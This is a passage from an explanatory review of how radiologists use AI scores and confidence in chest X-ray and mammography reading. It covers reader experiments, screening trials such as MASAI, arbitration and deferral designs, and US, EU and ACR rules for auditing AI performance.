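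The explanation also depends on a statistical model that the researchers hadn't registered in advance, and on the assumption that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture what they saw in the image. The finding that uncertain scores made radiologists less accurate doesn't depend on that statistical model, and it remained when the researchers changed how they built the reference standard.

Agarwal and colleagues also calculated who should read each X-ray, given how radiologists actually behaved. For airspace opacity, the best policy left many cases to the AI alone. Even if a missed finding was considered extremely harmful, the policy sent only 51% of cases to a radiologist, and usually withheld the AI's answer. If radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, the best policy would have sent far more cases to a radiologist with AI. This suggests that hiding an uncertain AI score can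 be better than showing it, at least until radiologists have some training in using one.

### Which radiologists benefit?

If AI helps some radiologists and harms others, a hospital might want to give it only to those who benefit. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) tested whether AI helps inexperienced or less accurate radiologists most, in 140 of the Collab-CXR radiologists and across 15 findings. AI's effect ranged from raising a radiologist's average error by 1.3 points to lowering it by 1.4, while unaided radiologists were off by 6 to 14 points. Years of experience, specialization in chest imaging and previous use of AI didn't predict who benefited.

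Radiologists' unaided accuracy didn't reliably predict how much they gained from AI either. When Yu and colleagues measured skill and improvement on separate cases, the relationship was not statistically significant. Weaker radiologists seemed to gain much more when both were measured on the same cases, but a radiologist who does badly partly through bad luck will usually do better the next time, with or without AI. The accuracy of the AI's predictions mattered more, with larger errors leading to worse results.

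This does not necessarily contradict the mammography and aneurysm studies, where experience protected readers when the AI was wrong. Yu and colleagues measured the effect over all cases, and experienced radiologists who resist the AI's mistakes may also reject its advice when it is right.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* returned to the question in November 2026 with all 227 radiologists. Their average accuracy over the 15 findings was 90.09% without AI and 90.61% with it, so AI removed about one error in twenty. Accuracy is so high partly because most of the findings are absent in most patients. The study also measured calibration, defined as the gap between a radiologist's average confidence and average accuracy. Someone who is 95% confident on average but right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 points.

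Among radiologists with similar unaided accuracy, those whose calibration gap was one standard deviation smaller gained an extra 0.49 percentage points from AI. This makes sense, because radiologists who know how often they are wrong should be better at judging when to take advice. Among radiologists with similar calibration, those whose unaided accuracy was one standard deviation lower gained an extra 0.69 points.

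The link with calibration is fragile, though. Calibration was predictive only after adjusting for accuracy. The link was not statistically significant when radiologists had the clinical history, as they normally would, or when the analysis used the expected calibration error instead of the simple gap. The analysis wasn't preregistered, and it can't show that training radiologists to be better calibrated would help them use AI.

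### Telling radiologists when to trust the AI

Some researchers have tried showing radiologists a separate signal of how reliable the AI is for each patient. At RSNA's conference in December 2026, Manisha Bahl presented a system that sorts AI results for mammograms into three zones: positive predictions that are likely to be reliable, reliable negative predictions, and uncertain results, for which radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement.

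Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, a news report on the presentation, gives these results:

| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% (93% in the report's summary) |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Sensitivity improved greatly by either figure, and the comparison with standard AI is the right one for judging the zones. But the negative predictive values don't apply to screening. Unaided radiologists were wrong in a third of the cases they called negative, which could only happen if a very large share of the women had cancer. If the radiologists' specificity was 80%, for example, about half of the women had cancer. In screening, with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the same radiologists would have a negative predictive value of about 99.7% without AI, so AI could barely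 improve it.

The other results are also hard to interpret. Specificity and AUC didn't differ significantly between readings with and without AI. If the zones let radiologists find a third more of all the cancers with no extra false alarms, the AUC should have risen clearly. The study may have been too small to detect a real change in either measure, in which case it could have missed a substantial rise in false alarms. Hall doesn't give the number of readers or cases. Bahl herself called for larger reader studies and tests in diverse screening populations.

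A warning about reliability is useful only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong, and some models aren't. In *Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2025), 11 radiologists predicted from MRI scans taken without contrast dye whether a tumour would light up if dye were used. Each read 100 cases, first alone and then, within the same week, with the AI's prediction. The AI's confidence averaged 9.81 out of 10 when it was right and was 10 out of 10 every time it was wrong. Seeing these scores would not have helped the radiologists, who saw the AI's predictions but apparently not its confidence.

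The predictions alone did help. The radiologists' balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) rose from 69.8% to 74.3%, though the AI by itself reached 82.4%. Their own confidence also became more informative:

| Radiologists' average confidence, out of 10 | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| When right | 7.09 | 7.61 |
| When wrong | 6.39 | 6.12 |

One plausible reason is that radiologists became surer when the AI's prediction matched their own and less sure when it didn't, as they might with a second reader's opinion. Some of the improvement could also come from practice, since the reading with AI always came second. The radiologists also agreed with each other more (kappa rose from 0.33 to 0.49), but they had all seen the same AI's predictions and may have shared its mistakes.

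Ruffle and colleagues argue that experience does predict who benefits from AI when the task is hard enough. In their study, more experienced radiologists were significantly more accurate than less experienced ones when using AI, but not when working without it. However, this finding relates experience to accuracy, not to how much each radiologist improved with AI, and 11 radiologists are too few to settle the disagreement with Yu and colleagues.

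A small test outside radiology suggests that people can follow an AI's wrong predictions even when they see an uncertainty score. For *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), Wang, Duell and colleagues showed five medical experts microscope images of blood cells, each with an AI's prediction and an uncertainty score. The experts agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses.

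Half of those 30 responses were to wrong predictions with low uncertainty scores, so the scores would have misled an expert who followed them. The study also had no comparison group without scores, which might have agreed with the wrong predictions even more often. The experts then saw which parts of the image had made the AI uncertain. This tended to lower their confidence in wrong predictions with high uncertainty, but its effect on those with low uncertainty was mixed.

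The case for showing uncertainty is still mostly theoretical. Radiologists respond to what an AI displays, but in the largest experiments they responded badly to scores in the middle of the scale. The best result for a reliability warning comes from a conference presentation of a study that used an artificial mix of cases. A convincing trial would randomize radiologists to see the same AI predictions with or without a reliability warning, include cases where the AI's prediction is wrong but its confidence is high, and count both false alarms and missed cancers. It should also run long enough for radiologists to learn how often the warnings are right.

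## When can AI act as a second reader or read alone?

Besides showing radiologists an AI's score, a screening programme can use the AI as one of the two readers of each mammogram, or use its score to decide how many radiologists look at the images. These uses save radiologists' time, and the AI can't sway a first reader who never sees its output. They also make an overconfident score more dangerous, because it could mean that nobody looks at a mammogram that shows a cancer.

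### Four ways to divide the reading

Programmes and researchers have tried four main designs, sometimes in combination:

| Design | What the AI does | When radiologists see its output | Are the readings independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second reader | Casts one of the two votes | At arbitration | Yes, until arbitration |
| Triage | Decides whether one or two radiologists read | Often before or during reading | Not if they see it |
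| Dismissal | Clears low-scoring examinations | Never, for cleared examinations | Cleared examinations have only the AI's reading |
| Deferral | Decides when it is certain and hands over other cases | Only if the programme shows it in deferred cases | Two human readings in deferred cases, none in the rest |

Independence matters for the same reason as with two radiologists: a reader who has seen the other's answer may repeat its errors.

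### MASAI: one radiologist for most women

MASAI, a Swedish trial, was the first to randomize women to screening with or without AI. One radiologist read examinations that the AI, Transpara, scored 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*. If a tenth of examinations score 10, the average examination has 1.1 readings instead of 2, or 45% fewer. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports an actual reduction of 44.2%.

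The AI also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. Two radiologists who read the same high-scoring examination could have followed the same marks, so their readings weren't fully independent.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The counts below come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

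| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers within two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to rule out a rise of more than 20% in interval cancers, and it narrowly did. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the result as "Fewer missed cancer cases", which slightly overstates the evidence, since a difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were large (38 versus 48) or of an aggressive type (43 versus 59), but these comparisons were only descriptive.

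The statistical evidence for the rise in sensitivity is stronger (p = 0.031), but the rise is harder to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 11. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at the next screening, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have harmed the woman. Lund University describes most of the extra cancers as small invasive cancers that had not reached the lymph nodes, which is encouraging, but a two-year follow-up can't show how many women benefited.

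MASAI is still the best evidence that a screening programme can use one radiologist instead of two for most women without missing many more cancers. It can't show whether the AI's triage or its marks on the images produced this result, so a programme that copied the triage but hid the marks might not get the same outcome.

### Germany: labels before reading, alerts after it

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. The AI, made by Vara, labelled 56.7% of examinations "normal" in the worklist, where radiologists could see the label before opening the images.

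When the software classified an examination as highly suspicious, the radiologist first read it without help. The software raised an alert and marked the suspicious area only if the radiologist judged the examination unsuspicious. It gave no assessment of examinations that were neither clearly normal nor highly suspicious.

Two radiologists still read every examination, and each chose whether to use the AI software. Those who didn't use it couldn't see its alerts. In the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used it for 152,970 women, so the other reading was independent of the AI. Both used it for the other 107,769 women.

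The software showed 2,233 alerts in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have flagged some of them. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were for real cancers. The timing of the alerts seems sensible because radiologists must form their own opinion before the AI can influence it.

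The overall comparison is less reliable than MASAI's because radiologists chose when to use the AI. Some read the examinations labelled "normal" in the AI software, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This gave the AI group easier cases. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's label and for which radiologists read each examination, and the adjustment changed the results considerably:

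| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers detected, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjustment roughly doubled the gain in detection and turned a higher recall rate into a slightly lower one. It is reasonable in principle, and a test with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as expected. But the claim that AI increased detection without increasing recalls depends on the statistical model.

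More than half of the adjusted gain was ductal carcinoma in situ, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of these women may have been treated unnecessarily, which is also a risk with the extra cancers that a second human reader finds.

### AI as an independent second reader

If AI fully replaces the second radiologist, the two readings can be independent. In *AI as an independent second reader in detection of clinically relevant breast cancers*, van Winkel, Peters and colleagues (2025) simulated this with 42,236 Dutch mammograms and four years of follow-up. They compared the recalls from actual double reading with those from one radiologist plus the AI system Transpara, where either reader could trigger a recall.

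| | Two radiologists | One radiologist and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recalls | 1,244 (2.9%) | 2,112 (5.0%) |
| Recalls of women whose cancer double reading had found | 291 | 282 |
| Recalls of women with a later interval cancer | – | 29 |
| Recalls of women with a cancer diagnosed after that | – | 38 |

Sensitivity over the four years rose by 8.4 percentage points. The AI seemed to flag cancers that two radiologists had not, and many of these were large or invasive by the time of diagnosis. But the programme would have recalled 868 more women, and van Winkel and colleagues assumed in their simulation that further tests would have found the cancer in every woman who was later diagnosed. They conclude that a programme would need effective arbitration to control the extra recalls.

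### What if only the AI is suspicious?

Arbitrators have to decide whether to believe the AI when a radiologist saw nothing wrong. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence from live screening in the ScreenTrustCAD study. Two radiologists and an AI from Lunit read each of about 55,000 mammograms. The radiologists read without seeing the AI's result, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion.

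One radiologist plus the AI would have found 4% more cancers than the two radiologists did, and the AI as the only initial reader would have found 2% fewer. Both results met the study's standard for being no worse than double reading. In each case, though, radiologists made the final decision about every woman the AI flagged.

AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reports what happened to the flags in the discussions. The last column is the product of the article's two sets of percentages.

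| Who flagged the mammogram | Recalled | Cancer among those recalled | Cancers found per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 14.2% | 3.4% | 0.5 |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% | 1.0 |
| Both radiologists | 57.2% | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 38.6% | 25% | 9.7 |
| All three | 82.6% | 34.2% | 28 |

Radiologists recalled women flagged only by the AI about a third as often as women flagged by a single radiologist, yet twice as many cancers were found per 100 AI flags. The researchers suggest that radiologists relied less on the AI than on a colleague, and may have dismissed real cancers. They acknowledge that the AI may instead have flagged signs that radiologists find harder to see. A panel that recalls only the most obvious cases will have a high cancer rate among its recalls, whether or not it dismisses many cancers. Follow-up for interval cancers should help distinguish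 these explanations.

The table also shows that an independent AI opinion can be valuable. When the AI agreed with one radiologist, the programme found about seven times as many cancers per 100 flags as when two radiologists agreed and the AI didn't. A programme that treats every pair of votes alike would ignore this difference.

#### Arbitrators overruled most of the AI's early catches

Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested arbitration directly. They took old mammograms from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader's decision with that of Google's AI. Pairs drawn from 22 experienced readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases, some from the workflow with AI and some from the original one with two humans. After exclusions, the study covered 45,602 women with 39 months of follow-up. The published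 percentages imply these counts:

| | Two humans, before arbitration | Two humans, after | Human and AI, before arbitration | Human and AI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at the original screen (352) | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Interval cancers (136) | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancers found at the next screen (235) | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Healthy women flagged | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

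Before arbitration, the human and AI together flagged 124 women whose cancers were originally found only later, compared with 51 for two humans. After arbitration the numbers were 31 and 21, so the AI's advantage had largely disappeared. Overall sensitivity and specificity were no worse than with two humans, but the AI didn't clearly lead to earlier detection.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* had earlier simulated the same AI as second reader and predicted 17.7% more detected cancers. In the study with real arbitrators, detection rose only from 7.6 to 7.8 per 1,000 women, a difference that could be due to chance. The two studies used different women, but the gap is a good reason to distrust simulations that leave out how arbitrators react to the AI.

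The arbitrators had reasons to dismiss some of the cancers the AI flagged. Warren and colleagues examined 93 cancers that the AI had flagged and the arbitrators had dismissed. In 36 of the 84 whose location was known, the AI had marked the wrong place, so an arbitrator who saw healthy tissue there was right about that spot. In another 20 cases, the AI had marked the cancer but also marked other areas, which may have made the correct mark less convincing. The arbitrators also had to find the real cancers among thousands of false alarms, since 8,148 of the 8,732 cases involved no cancer.

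Arbitrators saw the software's marks but not its scores, so they couldn't distinguish a finding that barely crossed the AI's threshold from one it rated extremely suspicious. Warren and colleagues suggest showing a confidence value for each mark, or recalling women directly when the AI is very confident. Showing confidence values might help, but radiologists in the chest X-ray experiments used middling scores badly, so the idea needs testing with real arbitrators.

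Arbitration also reduces the time saved. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. If each arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading, reading time would fall by about a third, based on the counts for both centres, although Warren and colleagues put the saving at 40%. The AI also couldn't process 8.7% of examinations, which would still need two human readers.

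Raising the AI's threshold could make arbitration more efficient. In the British GEMINI study, *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the AI sent 1,345 cases for an extra human review. Reviewers recalled 55 women (4.1%, close to the Swedish rate for AI-only flags) and found 11 additional cancers. With a stricter threshold, the AI would have sent 896 cases, and reviewers would still have found 10 of the 11 cancers.

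### Dismissing examinations unread

Most mammograms are normal, so a programme could save more time by letting the AI clear the least suspicious ones. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* simulated this with 122,969 Norwegian examinations. Clearing those with Transpara scores of 1 to 5 halved the reading and lowered detection only from 6.1 to 6.0 cancers per 1,000. Clearing those with scores of 1 to 9 left radiologists with only the top-scoring group, but lowered detection to 5.3 per 1,000, a loss of about one in eight detected cancers.

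The German study suggests an even better balance between workload and detection. If radiologists had not read the examinations that AI had labelled "normal", their reading would have fallen by 56.7%, and the adjusted cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI. Radiologists found only 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations in the AI group.

That count may be too low, because the label could have made radiologists less careful. They spent a median of 16 seconds on these examinations, compared with 30 seconds on those with no label or alert. In the group read without the AI software, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that the AI had rated normal, nearly twice the rate found when they saw the label. Chance could explain the difference, though only barely. Radiologists switching to their usual software when a "normal" examination looked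 suspicious could also explain it. Follow-up for interval cancers would show how many cancers went undetected at screening.

#### A statistical limit on missed cancers

A hospital that dismisses examinations needs to know how many cancers the dismissed group could contain, not just how many have been found so far. *TRUST* (Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues, 2026) calculates an upper limit for the rate of cancer in that group.

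In a test on mammograms from Newfoundland and Labrador, the AI dismissed 19.7% of 4,797 cases, or about 947. The published figures imply that one of these was a cancer, a rate of 0.11%. The true rate could be higher, since a group this size could contain just one cancer by luck. The Clopper–Pearson method puts the 99% upper limit at 0.70%, because at that true rate, 947 cases would include one cancer or none only 1% of the time.

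Shafie and colleagues also use a limit of this kind during training. Before each pass through the training images, the software finds the highest dismissal threshold that keeps the upper limit on the share of cancer images at or below 1%, this time with 95% confidence. Training then penalizes the network for any cancer image that scores below that threshold or less than 0.10 above it, which pushes the scores of cancer images away from the dismissal range.

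This worked better than ordinary training. The best alternative dismissed only 15.5% of the Newfoundland cases at the same target of keeping 98% of cancers for human review. On a second dataset, the new method again dismissed the most cases but had the lowest AUC of the five methods tested, so a developer who chose a model by AUC would have picked the wrong one for this job.

The 0.70% limit is weak evidence of safety. About 2.5% of the test cases were cancers, four times the rate in ordinary screening. In a population with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, a hospital could meet the limit by dismissing women at random, since about 0.6% of them would have cancer. The share of all cancers that the AI dismisses is more informative. The AI dismissed 1 of 119 cancers here, and the same statistical method gives an upper limit of about 5% for that share.

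Shafie and colleagues also chose the threshold using only 30 cancers, from a separate fifth of the data. To keep at least 98% of them, the AI had to keep all 30, so the lowest-scoring cancer alone determined the threshold. The model is also much weaker than the commercial products, with an AUC of about 0.72. The method is more promising than this model, and a hospital could apply the same limit to a better one.

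### Reading alone only when certain

Deferral uses an estimate of the uncertainty in each case to decide when the AI should act. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) describes how Sarah Verboom and colleagues in the Netherlands tested it on 41,469 mammograms taken between 2003 and 2018. For each examination, the AI scored the probability of cancer and estimated its own uncertainty. If it was certain, it either cleared the woman or recalled her. Otherwise two radiologists read the examination as usual.

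The researchers compared several measures of uncertainty. They divided the women into two equal groups, set the thresholds on one and tested them on the other. The best measure was the entropy of the average cancer probability for the most suspicious region.

| | Standard double reading | AI with deferral |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations that radiologists read | 100% | 61.9% |
| Recalls per 1,000 | 23.9 | 23.6 |
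| Cancers detected per 1,000 | 6.7 | 6.6 |

The AI performed better on cases classed as certain, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 for uncertain cases. The certain cases included 9.8 cancers per 1,000 examinations, slightly more than the uncertain ones, so they weren't just the healthy women. The AI's sensitivity in the certain cases was 85.4%, compared with 88.9% for two radiologists.

#### The cancer it was certain about

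The AI missed one cancer that the screening programme had found, and it would not have passed that case to radiologists. The table compares this cancer with two others that the AI would have missed on its own but passed to radiologists.

| Woman | Cancer | AI score | Uncertainty | Result with deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 63 years old | Invasive | 44 | 0.98 | Radiologists read it |
| 67 years old | Invasive | 40 | 0.86 | Radiologists read it |
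| 52 years old | In situ | 30 | 0.57 | AI cleared it |

The 52-year-old had calcifications in her right breast. The first radiologist gave the breast BI-RADS category 1 (negative) and the second gave it category 4 (suspicious). Arbitration led to a recall, which revealed ductal carcinoma in situ. The programme found this cancer only because the two radiologists disagreed. If the AI had read alone, its confident negative result would have prevented that disagreement and she would not have been recalled. She would not have been recalled if the AI had replaced the second radiologist either, because both readings would have been negative.

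In these three cases the uncertainty rises with the score. If entropy is the measure, the rule may mostly send middle scores to radiologists and leave the extremes to the AI. That can work well if extreme scores are usually right, but it won't catch a cancer that gets a very low score. Verboom argues that the probability alone is a poor guide to certainty because neural networks tend to be overconfident. A measure that could detect an unfamiliar scanner or an unusual image would address that problem more directly.

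Deferral also sends radiologists the cases they find hardest. In Allegretto's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening*, Verboom says radiologists made more mistakes on examinations where the AI was uncertain. They might do better if they spent the saved time on those cases, or worse if they had only difficult mammograms to read. A simulation that reuses their old decisions can't measure either effect.

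The workload saving of 38% is smaller than MASAI's 44%, even though at least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI. A programme whose main aim is to save time therefore has little reason to prefer this version of deferral. Verboom notes that most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram, and suggests having radiologists check the AI's recalls. This would add very little work, because the AI alone would make about 19% of the recall decisions, or roughly 4 or 5 per 1,000 examinations. Checking the examinations the AI clears would use up much more of the saving.

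### EDITH

Lund University says many Swedish regions have started using AI in screening. Radboudumc's *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists* says the Netherlands hasn't, partly because its national IT infrastructure isn't ready.

The United Kingdom is running a large trial first. EDITH (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) began recruiting in November 2026 at Cambridge University Hospitals, the first of 30 sites. *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (CNA, 2026) reports that it will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years and cost £10 million. *NHS Launches the World's Largest AI Breast Screening Trial* (Faisal, 2026) reports that women invited for routine screening take part unless they opt out.

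EDITH mainly tests AI as a second reader and aims to have most mammograms checked by one specialist instead of two. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram during the trial, as Zhang (2026) reports in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, a Chinese news article on the launch. The trial therefore won't show whether AI can safely clear women on its own.

It could show whether arbitrators in a working clinic still overrule the AI on most of the cancers it catches early. This may take a while, because interval cancers could appear up to three years after the last women to join have their mammograms.

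## How should an imaging AI's confidence be audited?

A trial such as EDITH tests particular software on particular women. Hospitals will keep using that software as versions, scanners and patients change, so they need a way to keep checking its scores. Mammography facilities in the United States already have to run such a check on people, an outcome audit that compares radiologists' assessments with the patients' eventual diagnoses.

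### The audit that US law requires

The federal rule, set out in the eCFR (the online Code of Federal Regulations), makes each facility calculate three figures at least once a year, for each radiologist and for the whole group:

- Positive predictive value is the share of patients with a positive mammogram who have a breast cancer diagnosis within a year.
- Cancer detection rate is the number of women per 1,000 who have a positive or incomplete assessment after screening and a cancer diagnosis within a year.
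- Recall rate is the share of screening mammograms that radiologists assess as needing more imaging.

A mammogram counts as positive if the radiologist calls it "suspicious" or "highly suggestive of malignancy". The three measures have been compulsory since September 2024 under a rule (Federal Register, 2023) intended partly to give radiologists better feedback. One radiologist at each facility reviews the figures and tells colleagues their results. If the facility learns that a woman it imaged has breast cancer, it must also review her earlier mammograms.

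The rule sets no pass mark, so a facility with very poor results could pass inspection if it had calculated the three figures. *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, 2005) describes inspectors checking that each facility had a system for recording outcomes. Inspectors now check that the facility has calculated the figures, but the FDA doesn't expect them to record the values.

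The required figures also omit sensitivity, so a missed cancer affects them only indirectly, and they don't test calibration. For example, two radiologists might each send 100 women for biopsy, 25 of whom have cancer. The first finds cancer in 5% of the lesions graded 4A, 30% of those graded 4B and 80% of those graded 4C, while the second finds it in 25% of each. Both have a positive predictive value of 25%, even though the second radiologist's grades don't show which lesions are more likely to be cancer.

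The FDA holds that a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram, so the required audit attributes each result to a physician even when software influenced it. If recalls rise after a hospital installs an AI, the audit figures won't show whether the software or the radiologists caused the increase.

### Benchmarks, category 3 and what to leave out

The American College of Radiology (ACR) publishes performance benchmarks that the law doesn't provide. The audit chapter of BI-RADS v2025 gives benchmarks for screening mammography and ranges that an expert panel considers acceptable. The benchmarks draw on the BCSC and the National Mammography Database, an ACR registry that lets practices compare their results. With the ranges, a practice can judge how far from average is too far, which it couldn't do from an average alone. But the ranges are partly a judgement about what is tolerable,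 and being in the middle of one doesn't show that a practice's radiologists make correct estimates.

The chapter also adds the outcomes of initial category 3 assessments to the basic audit. This is the closest the routine audit comes to a calibration test, because category 3 has a stated ceiling of 2% on the likelihood of cancer, and a practice can count how many women given that assessment turn out to have cancer.

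Another addition is an entry called "What Not to Audit". Under federal rules, for example, facilities leave out mammograms of women whose cancer a biopsy has already proved, and those taken to check the position of a marker after a biopsy, so that an old finding doesn't count as a new one. An AI audit needs the same exclusions, so that software isn't credited with detecting a tumour that was already known.

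Changes in definitions can also distort comparisons. The 2025 version counts two forms of lobular carcinoma in situ (abnormal cells confined to the breast's lobules) as cancer, but the 2013 version did not. If a practice switched definitions between audits, its positive predictive value could rise slightly even with the same radiologists and the same kinds of patients.

### Scoring colleagues or learning from them

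Most other scans have no equivalent of the mammography audit, and many American departments have relied on colleagues' opinions instead. In RADPEER, the ACR's scoring system, a radiologist who opens an earlier scan for comparison also scores a colleague's report on it. A score of 1 means agreement, 2 means an understandable discrepancy, and 3 means a discrepancy on something radiologists should get right most of the time. The reviewer can also note whether the discrepancy was likely to matter to the patient.

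Many departments have since moved from scoring to peer learning. Departments complained that reviewers disagreed about scores and were reluctant to mark down colleagues, so reported error rates were often implausibly low. Radiologists also tended to see the scores as a threat and learned little from a number alone. In peer learning, radiologists submit instructive cases, including good catches and misses, and a coordinator presents them without names so the group can discuss what happened and what to change.

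The numbers were also statistically weak. If a radiologist has a true discrepancy rate of 3%, a review of 200 reports will usually find between 2 and 11 discrepancies, or 1% to 5.5%. A ranking of a department's radiologists based on such figures would mostly reflect chance.

Peer learning can't produce an error rate, because people choose the cases for being interesting. An AI audit therefore needs both a count of how often the scores are wrong and case discussions to explain why. Scoring an AI is less awkward than scoring radiologists, because a radiologist's score can affect their career. But radiologists who followed or overruled the AI may still be less willing to report a case if the audit feels like a test of the staff.

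### What regulators ask of AI

According to *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026), the FDA has authorised about 1,600 AI-based devices. Radiology has more of these than any other specialty, and most devices go through the 510(k) pathway, which is for products similar to one already on the market.

In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance on what companies should submit for AI-enabled devices. Its examples of performance measures are the AUC, sensitivity, specificity, predictive values and likelihood ratios, all with confidence intervals. The FDA also recommends reporting results by patient group, site and the equipment that produced the data, and for each threshold that users can select. A hospital could use these breakdowns to spot problems such as the low AI scores on Philips mammograms.

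However, the draft is not binding, and the FDA has put the final version on its "B-List" of lower-priority planned guidance. A company can get clearance without publishing a calibration result, as the public summary for Lunit's mammography software shows.

Two other FDA documents affect what an audit has to track. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) covers plans in which a company describes future changes to its software so that it can make them later without a new submission. As a result, this year's scores may come from a different model than last year's. In August 2026, FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are in use.

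#### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and treats AI-enabled medical devices as high-risk, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*. Its main duties won't apply to these devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, according to a table from FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cites late technical standards as one reason compliance has been harder than expected. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

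Once the duties apply, companies will have to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and declare it in the instructions for use, along with the measures they used. The Act doesn't specify calibration as one of those measures or explicitly require an uncertainty estimate for each case, so a company could presumably declare only an AUC. The missing technical standards could add both requirements.

The EU could also reduce these duties before they take effect. The new Article 2(13), reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows limits on specific requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection, and the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to adopt the details. Team-NB, an association of the bodies that certify medical devices, says the AI Act's requirements remain directly applicable for now. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects the planned revision of device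 law to resolve the overlap between that law and the Act. The Commission's December 2025 proposal would make the device rules the primary framework.

#### The ACR's practice parameter and registry

The ACR comes closest to recommending what an audit of confidence needs. In 2026 its Council approved recommendations for using AI, announced in ACR's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI*. The text put to the Council, which two ACR commissions developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, recommends that practices monitor accuracy, calibration, drift and performance in subgroups, and log when radiologists accept, reject or override the AI. What appears to be an earlier ACR draft covers performance tracking but doesn't mention calibration.

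The practice parameter only encourages manufacturers to provide confidence scores or uncertainty estimates where regulation allows. The ACR describes its practice parameters as educational tools, not rules, so none of this is compulsory. Facilities that follow this one can earn a quality designation called ARCH-AI, as AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* reports.

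| | Legal force | Calibration | Uncertainty for each case |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | None | Not required | Not required |
| EU AI Act | Binding on medical devices from August 2028 | Not specified | Not specified |
| ACR practice parameter | None | Practices should monitor it | Manufacturers encouraged to report it |

The ACR also offers tools, including a calculator that predicts how a commercial AI product will perform at a practice's own disease prevalence. A hospital where clots are rare could use it to learn that most of a clot detector's flags will be false alarms.

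The other is Assess-AI, a national registry. It collects AI results, patient demographics, examination details and output from radiology reports, according to ACR's *American College of Radiology Launches Landmark Artificial Intelligence Quality Registry*. Axis Imaging News' *ACR Launches AI Quality Registry* says the registry analyses how well the AI results agree with the radiology reports.

Agreement with the radiologist's report is quick and easy to measure, but it is a poor substitute for patient outcomes. A cancer that both the AI and the radiologist miss counts as agreement, while one that the AI marks and the radiologist wrongly dismisses counts as an AI error. Agreement also rises when radiologists follow the software's mistakes, so a registry could show improving results while automation bias got worse. For mammography, an obvious remedy is to link Assess-AI to the National Mammography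 Database, since the ACR runs both and the database already holds biopsy results.

### An audit by score band

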